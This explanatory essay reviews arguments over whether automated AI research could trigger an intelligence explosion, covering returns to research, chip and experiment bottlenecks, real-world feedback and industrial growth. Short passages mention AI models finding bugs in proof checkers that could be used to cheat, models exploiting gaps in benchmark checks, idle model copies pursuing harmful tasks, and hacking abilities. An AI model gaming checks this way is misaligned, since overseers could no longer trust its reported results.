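Neither estimate is strong evidence about what automated researchers will do. The version with experiments also assumes that researchers don't get better at learning from small tests. If AI researchers could get the same information from experiments a tenth of the size, they could run ten times as many on the same chips. Whether AI researchers can do this probably matters more than what human researchers did between 2014 and 2024.

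Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could investigate this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### More researchers or better ones

In the models so far, many weak researchers are equivalent to a smaller number of strong ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

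Tadepalli separates efficiency, which is how much research AI gets out of each unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the AIs finish their tasks quickly and then wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips run no more AI researchers than before but have to cover more tasks. An explosion therefore needs the returns on both to be above 1.

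For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff grow about 2.4-fold. Comparing the logarithms of these growth rates gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. This is weak evidence that the return exceeds 1, because the range extends well below 1 and the estimate falls to about 0.84 if research input triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

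The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Based on the lengths of METR's tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and most of the rest to more compute. The resulting return is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate relies on 96 test tasks having roughly the same mix of lengths as real AI research, which seems doubtful for projects that take months.

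Tadepalli then drew random values from the plausible range of each input, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not a 49% chance, because the ranges only reflect disagreement among published estimates. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

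An explosion is possible in Tadepalli's model even with an elasticity of 0.61, because the scarce input is human work and AI keeps reducing the share of tasks that need it. In Whitfill and Wu's version with experiments, the experiments are the scarce input, and better AI doesn't reduce the need for them. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute for experiments and training, so its results can't show that those bottlenecks are harmless.

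### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Buying more chips makes research faster, but it doesn't necessarily make the loop sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) distinguishes the two effects with a reproduction number like the one for an infectious disease. This number equals the boost that better AI gives to later research, multiplied by the fraction of that boost that survives testing and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder.

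Suppose a small improvement in AI would make later research 30% more productive, but failed tests and slow reviews erase half of that gain. If the next improvement is also 10% harder to find, the reproduction number is 15 divided by 10, or 1.5, and improvements build on each other. If only a fifth of the gain survived, the number would be 0.6 and each improvement's effect would fade.

In Burtsev's basic model, adding compute or staff produces gains faster but also uses up easy ideas faster, so the reproduction number stays the same. A company can therefore progress very quickly without a self-sustaining loop, and such a loop can start before anyone notices progress accelerating.

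Physical infrastructure can also limit how much AI capability a company can deploy without directly changing the reproduction number. A company short of data centres might have a self-amplifying research loop but be unable to run its best model for many customers. But Burtsev allows that scarce compute can lower the reproduction number more directly, because if ideas pile up faster than anyone can test them, a smaller fraction of the gains survives. Whitfill and Wu describe the same kind of bottleneck.

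The length of a development cycle also limits how fast gains can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an initial gain takes at least about ten months to double, however many chips the company has. Self-amplification can also end. In Burtsev's illustrative model, a loop with a constant gain of 3 starts with a reproduction number of 1.5 and falls below 1 a third of the way to the limit of its current methods. A new research approach could move that limit.

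The loop can also span more than one company. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other. Their combined number is 1.1, so they can sustain the loop together, though neither could alone.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop by multiplying three links:

1. how much research effort improves algorithms
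2. how much better algorithms raise AI capability
3. how much more capable AI adds to research effort

A product above 1 means progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public counterpart of Anthropic's AECI. Their estimates for the first two links imply that, for progress to accelerate, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

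The third link is the hardest to measure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had little clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. Even if that figure is accurate, it comes to only about 9% per point over those 16 points, which is below the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would require roughly a tenfold gain.

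Naam's estimate of a 5- to 10-fold shortfall is based on the same model. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures imply a much smaller shortfall, a little under twofold. Much of the difference between such estimates can come from the assumed productivity gain. Using the 1.4- to 2-fold gain from METR's survey instead of the fourfold figure raises the shortfall to about 3.5- to 7-fold. Naam's range is therefore reasonable for someone who distrusts Anthropic's self-reports, but it isn't a measurement of the loop.

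*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's broader case, which also relies on OpenAI's data showing that AI automates only short pieces of research. Naam adds that progress needs exponentially more money and compute and shows no sign of accelerating yet. The last point was stronger when Naam made it in September than after METR's November finding of faster progress at Anthropic.

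#### Objections to the choice of axes

The size of a point on the index is arbitrary, but changing it doesn't change the result. If Epoch AI made each point half as large, the threshold would fall from 15% per point to about 7.5%, and the observed gain would also halve, to about 4.5%. Cunningham and colleagues note that the strength of the loop as a whole doesn't depend on the scale.

The scale affects whether a chart appears to show acceleration. A model family that gains the same number of points on the index every year follows a straight line. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, so that line means exponential growth in capability. A straight line doesn't show that AI's practical usefulness is growing steadily.

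Smith describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up over time but with diminishing returns, since each unit of progress required more research spending than the last. Progress relative to spending is the better guide to whether a loop can sustain itself, while progress over time better indicates how soon its effects will arrive.

Averaging over 16 points also probably understates how much the latest models add per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. Anthropic staff have informally reported a 12-fold speed-up, which would be roughly enough for such an acceleration if the reports were accurate, covered the whole research effort and applied to the same 16 points. All three conditions are doubtful, especially the last, because the reports concern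 newer internal models that presumably score higher.

#### Algorithms that need larger computers

The calculation also assumes that better algorithms and more training compute can replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that algorithms for the main phase of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so some of the best ideas may help only in large training runs.

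In the simplest model, capability is algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute. If compute stays at 100 and algorithmic quality rises from 100 to 1,000, capability rises tenfold. In an extreme alternative model, quality counts only up to the amount of compute available, so the same improvement adds nothing until the company gets more chips, even if the loop keeps finding better algorithms.

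Researchers might also have found so many large-scale algorithms because they expected ever larger computers. With a fixed stock of chips, they could instead look for ideas that suit the computers they have. Past data can't easily distinguish these explanations, because AI companies have never stopped expanding their compute long enough to test them.

### Chip limits and danger

If chips and experiments slow the loop, people will have more time to react. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that an explosion could compress years of progress into months, making AI much harder to oversee. A strong bottleneck would make this less likely and chip regulation more useful. Forethought points out that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware or setting compute thresholds, which rapid software progress could make outdated.

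But a bottleneck on further improvement doesn't limit what the existing software can do. If the loop stalls right after producing a system that can do all of AI research, that system may already be good enough at programming to break into other companies' computers.

Forethought estimates that a company with enough compute to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If most of those copies are waiting for experiments, the company has a reason to use their chips for other work. A person could then use those chips for a harmful task, or the copies could pursue one by mistake, even if the research bottleneck remains.

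The stock of chips can grow as well. Cunningham and colleagues include an economic loop in which better AI brings in revenue that the company spends on more compute. Local opposition can interrupt this loop. It forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. This is a physical limit, but it hinders a company building medical software as much as one building a dangerous system.

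## Feedback from the world as a condition for general ability

A software loop with plenty of chips could still run out of things to learn from. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may automate AI research, but doubts that a data centre cut off from the rest of the economy would then work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a large company. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He argues that an isolated loop would keep raising its benchmark scores and seem to approach superintelligence, but the gains wouldn't carry over to anything outside the laboratory.

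His argument has five steps:

1. Nobody gets good at most tasks without practice, and this applies to AI systems too.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help, because for most tasks there are no examples.
4. Simulated practice doesn't help either. The loop can't score a task it doesn't understand, and some of the data depends on choices that people haven't made yet.
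5. So AI will become good at most things outside programming only as companies put it to work throughout the economy.

Reed thinks superintelligence will depend on slow and expensive deployment, and that a private burst of research won't be enough. He doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, or that the world will look normal in 50 years.

### Where practice comes from

Reed supports the first step by pointing to how uneven AI systems' abilities are. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but be unable to practise law, and it can lose at noughts and crosses. He attributes this to training data, arguing that models are good at whatever tasks they have been trained on.

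Companies now supply much of that practice through *training environments*, which are automatically scored tasks that a model attempts repeatedly. Reed describes how an engineer at Mechanize, one of these companies, spends a week building an environment to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. At that rate, fixing 10,000 failures would take about 200 years of engineering work. Reed sees this as a sign that skills don't transfer far beyond the tasks they were learned on, since otherwise nobody would need to fix failures one by one. He admits that he may be underrating this kind of training, and that Mechanize seems to expect it to generalise.

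The week of engineering it takes to build an environment is probably a temporary obstacle. The work is mostly programming, which AI is already good at, so a self-improvement loop could build its own environments much faster. Knowing what to reward would be harder. A model could write a fair test of tax software by reading the tax rules, which are public, but a test of how well a model calms angry customers needs someone who knows what calms them.

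According to Reed, the internet contains descriptions of most tasks and advice about them, but no record of anyone doing the work. Programming is the main exception, because published code is the work itself. He guesses that without the internet, bringing AI to its current level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks are in that position now. For example, he is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several new drone designs would help Ukraine most. A model could help with the design, but someone would have to fly the prototypes and see how they fail.

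This is why he dismisses *sample efficiency*, the amount a system learns from each example. Even a system that learns 1,000 times as much from each example can't learn if it has no examples.

Some of the missing data doesn't exist yet, such as flight data for a drone that nobody has built, but companies already have huge amounts of email, repair logs and recorded sales calls that show people doing real work. An AI company can't download these, but it can try to buy them. Reed recognises this, and argues that the owners of such data have more power than they realise. He also suggests that an AI company could hire workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, or learn from its own legal and marketing work. All of this costs money and takes time, but the company could do it before its models were good enough to sell for the job.

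Patel and Reed draw opposite conclusions from similar evidence about data. Reed notes that better data seems to explain more of AI's progress than better algorithms do, so he doubts that automated researchers could greatly improve sample efficiency. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and also found that data explained more of the progress. But most of the improvement in the data came from better ways of filtering and generating text. AI researchers can do that without being experts in other fields, so Patel expects automated researchers to do it too. His argument is a good one for subjects that people have written a lot about, but it doesn't help with the drones, because filtering can't supply missing flight data.

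### Code that passes the tests

A self-improvement loop also requires a way to measure improvement. Reed argues that tests measure it poorly, and his main evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix reported problems in open-source software. He writes that the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass the tests.

The finding matches a study that METR (2026) published in March. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted the AI results to allow for disagreement among reviewers. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and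 they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark. Some had poor style, some broke other code and some didn't fix the problem.

The graders are ordinary tests that run the code and check what it does, although Reed describes them as AI. He also takes the result to mean that test scores can rise without more changes being acceptable to maintainers. One comparison in METR's data fits this. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its changes were barely more likely to satisfy the maintainers. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done much better with maintainers than the model before it. Overall, METR found only weak evidence that maintainer approval was improving more slowly than test scores.

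METR doesn't consider the gap a fundamental limit. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. The result shows that a benchmark can overstate a model's usefulness, but Reed's argument also requires the gap to persist however good the loop gets at designing tests.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests taken from open-source projects may reject good solutions, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. It also notes that such flaws have become easier to detect. A loop might therefore improve its own tests to some extent by reading each test alongside the task description and finding contradictions, but this can't reveal preferences that the maintainers never wrote down.

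Maintainers can write their preferences down, though. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, asked more than 20 open-source developers to turn their standards into automatic checks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the 150 tasks they produced, each of which took a maintainer more than 40 hours. Task writers had to try to get a passing score on their own tasks with a deliberately wrong solution. They also wrote correct but unusual solutions to make sure the checks accepted them.

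In one task from a benchmark that Lu and colleagues published in June, the model has to write a helper function for warning messages and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line of a long warning and bypassed it for the rest. The program behaved correctly, but it would print warnings in two different places if someone later changed the helper. A maintainer would reject this code, and it fails the benchmark's checks. At publication, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%, and scored 51.8% on the full set.

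FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours of expert work, which supports Reed's view that good feedback takes a lot of work to produce. People have to supply the judgement behind the checks, but a loop can then reuse the finished checks any number of times without further input from the maintainers. This benefit lasts until models learn to exploit the remaining gaps in the checks or the projects change their standards.

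### Proofs that a computer can check

Reed writes that a system can't get good at solving problems without a source of them, and that "arduous interaction with the real world" is the only such source. Mathematics is a counterexample, because a computer can produce new conjectures forever and can completely check a proof written in a suitable formal language.

AI systems made major progress on this basis in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to a problem that had been open for roughly 90 years. An internal system proved that the equations of fluid motion can produce infinite speeds in a finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

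In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, made it with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed within about a day that it was correct:

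1. Experts in Lean and number theory had already made sure that the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, expresses the Riemann hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several independent programs checked every step of the proof.

Only the first check depends on human judgement about what the symbols mean. Without it, a system could produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

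A system could also try to cheat by looking for a bug in the proof checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, though Breitner hadn't seen an agent exploit one without being asked to. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof. To fool it, a system would need a contradiction in set theory or a fault in the computer running it. Goodhart's law is much less of a problem when the score is this close to the goal.

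These systems weren't fully isolated. They had learned from centuries of human mathematics, and an expert guided the months of work on the Riemann proof. In the Navier–Stokes case, Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The 377 results that OpenAI released in October are better evidence for an unattended loop. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that most of them came from a single prompt.

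Theoretical computer science is closer to AI research, because it studies algorithms. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, Andreas Maier (2026) describes an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, one of the main operations in training AI models. According to the proof, multiplying two large tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns, takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer, compared with about n^3 for the method taught in school. For tables with 10,000 rows, that is a billion steps instead of a trillion, ignoring a constant factor. That factor can be so large that a method like this is slower than the school method on any real computer.

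The gain can also be tiny even in theory. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) overturned a standard assumption about how hard it is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. An internal Anthropic model found the original proof. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992, which saves less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers. This is an important discovery for theorists but doesn't make software noticeably faster. Still, a loop can test whether an algorithm is useful by running it, so it can check both the theory and the practical benefit inside the data centre.

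Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, points out that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI companies need this less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but a company mostly wants to know which changes improve training. This is a reasonable argument that the loop can improve AI research, but a much weaker argument that the resulting system could run a hospital.

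Reed recorded a narration of his essay in August, before these results came out, and left the argument unchanged. The results don't refute all of it, because he makes an exception for tasks that people do entirely in text, but that exception now covers some of the hardest problems people have worked on.

### Weather records

Weather forecasters can't prove a forecast correct in advance, but they have decades of records. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on 39 years of these records. GraphCast uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours from now, then repeats this step with its own predictions until it reaches ten days ahead. It beat the best conventional system of its kind on 90% of the measures tested.

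Newer models do well on hurricanes too. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, by the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026), found that DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for most of the 2026 season, by up to 30% in five-day forecasts.

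Researchers could train and test these weather models without having to let them influence the weather. They could train the models on some years and test them on others, so the score measured how well they predicted real weather. An isolated self-improvement loop could train and test models this way on any records it had.

Weather is unusually well suited to learning from past records, because the laws of physics stay the same from year to year and a forecast doesn't change a hurricane's path. When a company lowers its prices based on past sales, its competitors may do the same, which makes those sales records a worse guide. Even weather forecasts depend on fresh measurements from satellites and weather stations. Without them, a data centre could build an excellent weather model but couldn't forecast tomorrow's rain.

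### Hayek and the limits of simulation

Reed's more ambitious argument against simulation comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner can't run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. One person knows about a half-empty ship, and another knows which machine is idle. Prices let them coordinate without sharing everything they know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even if they don't know why the price rose.

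Reed argues that some of the relevant data doesn't exist until people act, because people reveal what they want through what they choose in a market. This is a stronger claim than that knowledge is scattered, since someone could still collect scattered knowledge. A customer may not know whether a new kind of product is worth $50 until it is on the shelf, so no simulator could look up the answer, however intelligent. Reed says he isn't entirely sure he understands the Hayekian point, and adds in a footnote that Ludwig von Mises made it first.

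People can often predict choices that haven't been made yet. A drinks company can estimate demand for a new flavour from the sales of its old ones. A similar estimate for something as unfamiliar as the first smartphone would be much less reliable. A self-improvement loop could simulate millions of customers in either case, but the simulation's accuracy could be checked only after real customers had chosen.

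The argument also applies to people. No entrepreneur has data on a market that doesn't exist yet, but some are much better than others at guessing what will sell and noticing when they are wrong. To outdo them, an AI system needs to guess and adjust better than they do, but it doesn't need to know the answer beforehand. Human entrepreneurs have an advantage because they have spent their whole lives dealing with other people.

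Many goals don't depend on customers' preferences. Whether a bridge falls down, for example, doesn't depend on what people would pay for it. Where preferences do matter, the loop needs customers more than it needs factories. An online shop can show two versions of a page to different visitors and find out by evening which one sells more.

### Learning after deployment

An AI system may not need to know everything before it is deployed. People manage in new jobs because they learn as they go. A self-improvement loop could try to build a system that learns on the job far better than people do, so that it picks up whatever it lacks soon after deployment.

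Reed is sceptical of this objection, which he calls *continual learning*. Researchers in an isolated data centre would have to compare different learning methods, and he doesn't see how they could do this without a varied set of real problems like the one evolution had when it produced human learning.

This answer seems too strong, because researchers can measure learning without new contact with the world. Patel suggests timing how long a model takes to master a video game it has never seen. A loop could also hold back part of its real records, such as everything about one industry, and test how quickly a model learns from them. It is harder to tell whether a system that learns games quickly would also learn to negotiate quickly.

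Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, seems to doubt that skill at video games will quickly lead to full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online game shop, by next year, but that his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, expects superintelligence in 2027.

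Even a perfect learner has to wait for results, like the agent that orders a protein in Quinn's comparison. If a company deploys 10,000 copies of a model, the copies can try 10,000 sales pitches in a day and share what they learn, but none can find out that day whether the customers will renew their contracts next year.

The early commenters on *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a forum copy of Reed's essay, don't dispute Reed's answer. One commenter extends it to an AI that has wiped out humanity and wants to expand to other stars. The commenter thinks this situation would be so new to the AI that its training would be useless. This might be true, but it wouldn't prevent the extinction.

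### How much a little data can reveal

Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is a well-known argument that a sufficiently intelligent system needs very little data. In the story, a much smarter humanity receives a slow series of pictures from outside its universe. People have years to think about each one and eventually work out the physics and biology of the beings simulating them. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

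The blogger titotal (2023) disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, arguing that the pictures don't contain the information needed. By a rough calculation, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory at the Earth's surface are around one part in a billion, or less than a nanometre over a fall of one metre. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the effect is about a million times too small to see. Both theories therefore predict the same pixels, so none of the millions of bits in the frames helps to choose between them.

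Yudkowsky could reply that the system only has to think of the theory. This is fair, but an AI that can think of every possible theory still needs evidence to pick one. More intelligence helps a system use all the information in its data, but it can't add information that isn't there.

Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed a more practical version of the question. According to *It's Soon* (The Free Press Journal, 2026), he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

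The records from 1911 contain much better evidence than the apple. Einstein had already published special relativity, and mathematicians had developed the geometry that general relativity would use. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity gives the right figure. A rival theory that Gunnar Nordström published in 1913 gives a shift in the wrong direction, so a system could have rejected it without new observations.

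Patel mentions a similar test with knowledge up to 1700, which would be far harder. Nobody had yet noticed the problem with Mercury's orbit, so a system might guess the theory but would have almost no reason to believe it.

If a system passed the 1911 test, it would show that AI can get a revolutionary theory out of existing records. This would be strong evidence against the idea that every major discovery needs new experiments. The result would be weaker evidence about medicine, where a few elegant equations rarely settle anything. A failure would be hard to interpret, because today's models learn from far more text than people had written by 1911.

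The test is also easier to score than a real discovery. We know that general relativity is a good theory partly because astronomers measured the bending of starlight during an eclipse in 1919. A self-improvement loop that produced an equally radical theory today might have to wait for someone to make the measurements needed to test it.

### Which tasks need contact with the world

Whether a loop needs feedback from the world depends on how it can find out that it has succeeded.

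| How the loop can tell | Examples | What it can do in isolation |
|---|---|---|
| By computation | Proving a theorem, making code run faster | Practise for as long as it has chips and ideas |
| From records | Forecasting past weather, following a project's coding conventions | Improve until it has learned what the records contain |
| Only by acting | Pricing a new kind of product, testing a new drone in battle | Prepare, and make guesses that it can't check |

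Many jobs involve all three. A programmer adding a feature to an app can run tests to see whether it works and read the existing code to see how the team likes things done, but neither will show whether customers will use the feature. An isolated loop could become very good at the first two parts and still build features that customers don't want.

Tasks can also move between these groups. Once someone has flown the drone and saved the data, others can learn from the flight without repeating it. Reed relays Herbie Bradley's point that tasks can move in the other direction as companies deploy AI, because the work that remains may change and old records of it become less useful.

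Reed suggests that AI policy's growing focus on automated AI research and on models that companies use internally may be misplaced, because he expects progress to depend on deployment. However, AI can be dangerous without being a general superintelligence, and some dangerous abilities can be developed without deployment. In a self-improvement loop, an AI system can practise breaking into software on its own copy of the program, where it gets immediate feedback on whether the attack worked. Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have already found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

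## Turning software gains into physical output

If a self-improvement loop designs a promising drug, someone still has to manufacture it and test it in people. Better software can cut the design work to almost nothing, but the time it takes to get the drug to patients then depends on the remaining steps.

### How the slow steps limit the whole

Suppose AI makes one part of a process S times faster and leaves the rest alone. If that part used to take up a fraction p of the total time, then

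speed-up of the whole process = 1/((1 − p) + p/S)

This formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If a product takes 50 days to design and 50 to build, an AI that designs 1,000 times faster cuts the project from 100 days to just over 50, making it about twice as fast. If design takes 90 of the 100 days, the same AI cuts the project to about 10 days, making it about 10 times as fast.

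| Share of time that AI speeds up (p) | Speed-up if S = 10 | Speed-up if S = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

When AI does half of the work, making it 1,000 times faster instead of 10 times faster does little to speed up the whole process. Extending AI to steps it couldn't do before helps far more. A self-improvement loop that only gets better at what it already does well therefore soon stops making production much faster.

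### Ten years for a drug

Drug development shows how small p can be. According to ASPE, the policy office of the US health department, the work before human trials takes about 31 months on average and the clinical phase takes about 95. If AI did the preclinical work 1,000 times faster, the total would fall from 126 months to just over 95, a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

Small companies spend longer on the early work. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers nine companies and reports median times of 5.1 years from first financing to first trial and 7.9 years from first trial to approval. Removing the early years entirely would make the whole process roughly 1.7 times as fast.

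Most of the remaining time goes on trials. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that from 2011 to 2020 the first phase of trials averaged 2.3 years, the second 3.6 and the third 3.3, while the regulatory process averaged 1.3. A regulator that decided instantly would therefore save 1.3 years out of 10.5. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the median US review had already fallen from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in the decade to 2022.

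The formula treats these durations as fixed, but they can change. Covid-19 vaccines went from first trials to emergency authorisation in about seven months, because governments paid companies to run steps in parallel and the virus was spreading so fast that trials quickly had enough infections to compare. Alzheimer's trials can't be shortened in the same way, because a trial of a drug meant to slow mental decline has to last long enough for the untreated patients to decline.

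The formula also measures only delay and leaves out the quantity of output. BIO, the American biotechnology trade group, reports that a drug entering its first trial has a 7.9% chance of approval. If AI chose candidates well enough to double that chance, the same number of candidates would produce twice as many medicines. That could be an enormous benefit, but each drug would still take about ten years, so the increase wouldn't show up in approvals for most of a decade.

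### The industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) gives the main argument that the slow steps in turning software gains into physical output will speed up. An industrial explosion is accelerating growth in physical output, which could begin once AI and robots can build more factories and robots. Forethought, which describes the work as a rough research note, expects the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion and to be slower at first.

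It gives several reasons for the lag. Physical tasks are more varied than AI research, and companies have far more records of office work than of manual work. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years. A company can also run millions of copies of a powerful model almost immediately after training it, but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

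Forethought divides the industrial explosion into three stages:

1. **AI directs human workers.** A worker's phone streams video and sound to an AI, which gives advice on every step and reorganises the factory around what it sees.
2. **Robots replace the workers.** Factories full of robots make the parts, machines and buildings for more such factories.
3. **Very small machines do the building.** Small things are quicker to make, so engineers keep shrinking the machinery until it works at the scale of molecules.

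The first stage needs only software and people willing to follow its instructions. Forethought estimates that this stage would raise physical output about tenfold: a factor of 2 from better workers, 3 from better-run organisations and 2 from office workers moving into manual jobs.

The factor of 3 looks too high. It comes from comparing the best firms with average ones, but some of that difference has nothing to do with management. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, by the researcher Damon Binder, finds that the best tenth of American factories produce roughly 50% more than the average from the same inputs. Binder attributes only about a third of the differences between factories to things AI could fix, and the rest to pricing, location and measurement error. That would mean a gain of less than 20%, compared with the 200% implied by a factor of 3.

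### How quickly robots could double

Forethought makes two estimates for the start of the second stage, both of which assume today's machinery and unlimited AI to run it.

The first estimate is based on American manufacturers, which in 2022 produced about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital they used. If all of that output were new factories and machines, their physical capital would double in about two years. Running factories day and night under better management might cut this to a year or less.

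The second estimate is based on a single robot. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in about five months. Building new factories for the robots, and doing so quickly, would cost much more, which brings the estimate back to roughly a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) makes a similar calculation and also gets a payback time of under six months.

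Payback times are an unreliable guide because they value a robot's work at today's wages, and the millionth robot welder would earn much less than the first. Forethought's conclusion is also not entirely consistent, since the main text suggests a doubling time of about a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

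After that, robots should get cheaper as companies make more of them. Across the economy, costs halve after about three doublings of production, and Forethought assumes that halving the cost of robots doubles their growth rate. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. At this rate of acceleration, twelve doublings would multiply the number of robots about 4,000-fold in less than six years.

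Forethought thinks the eventual doubling time could be days or weeks, because fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that fast self-reproduction is possible, but their environment already supplies their food. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* objects that a solar-powered factory needs energy to copy itself, which limits how fast it can double. This is a serious objection for any factory that runs on today's solar panels, which take about a year to generate the energy used to make them.

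### Counting what each industry needs

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, avoids the problem with wages by asking how fast machinery can reproduce itself. Binder starts with the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other, then adds the equipment each industry needs, how fast it wears out, and the robots and chips that would replace its workers. From these, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow if it reinvested all its output.

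With only one industry, the calculation is simple. If $100 of machinery produces $80 of new machinery a year and loses $20 to wear, the stock grows at 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months. With several industries, the calculation also has to keep them in proportion, since extra steel is useless without the electricity to work it.

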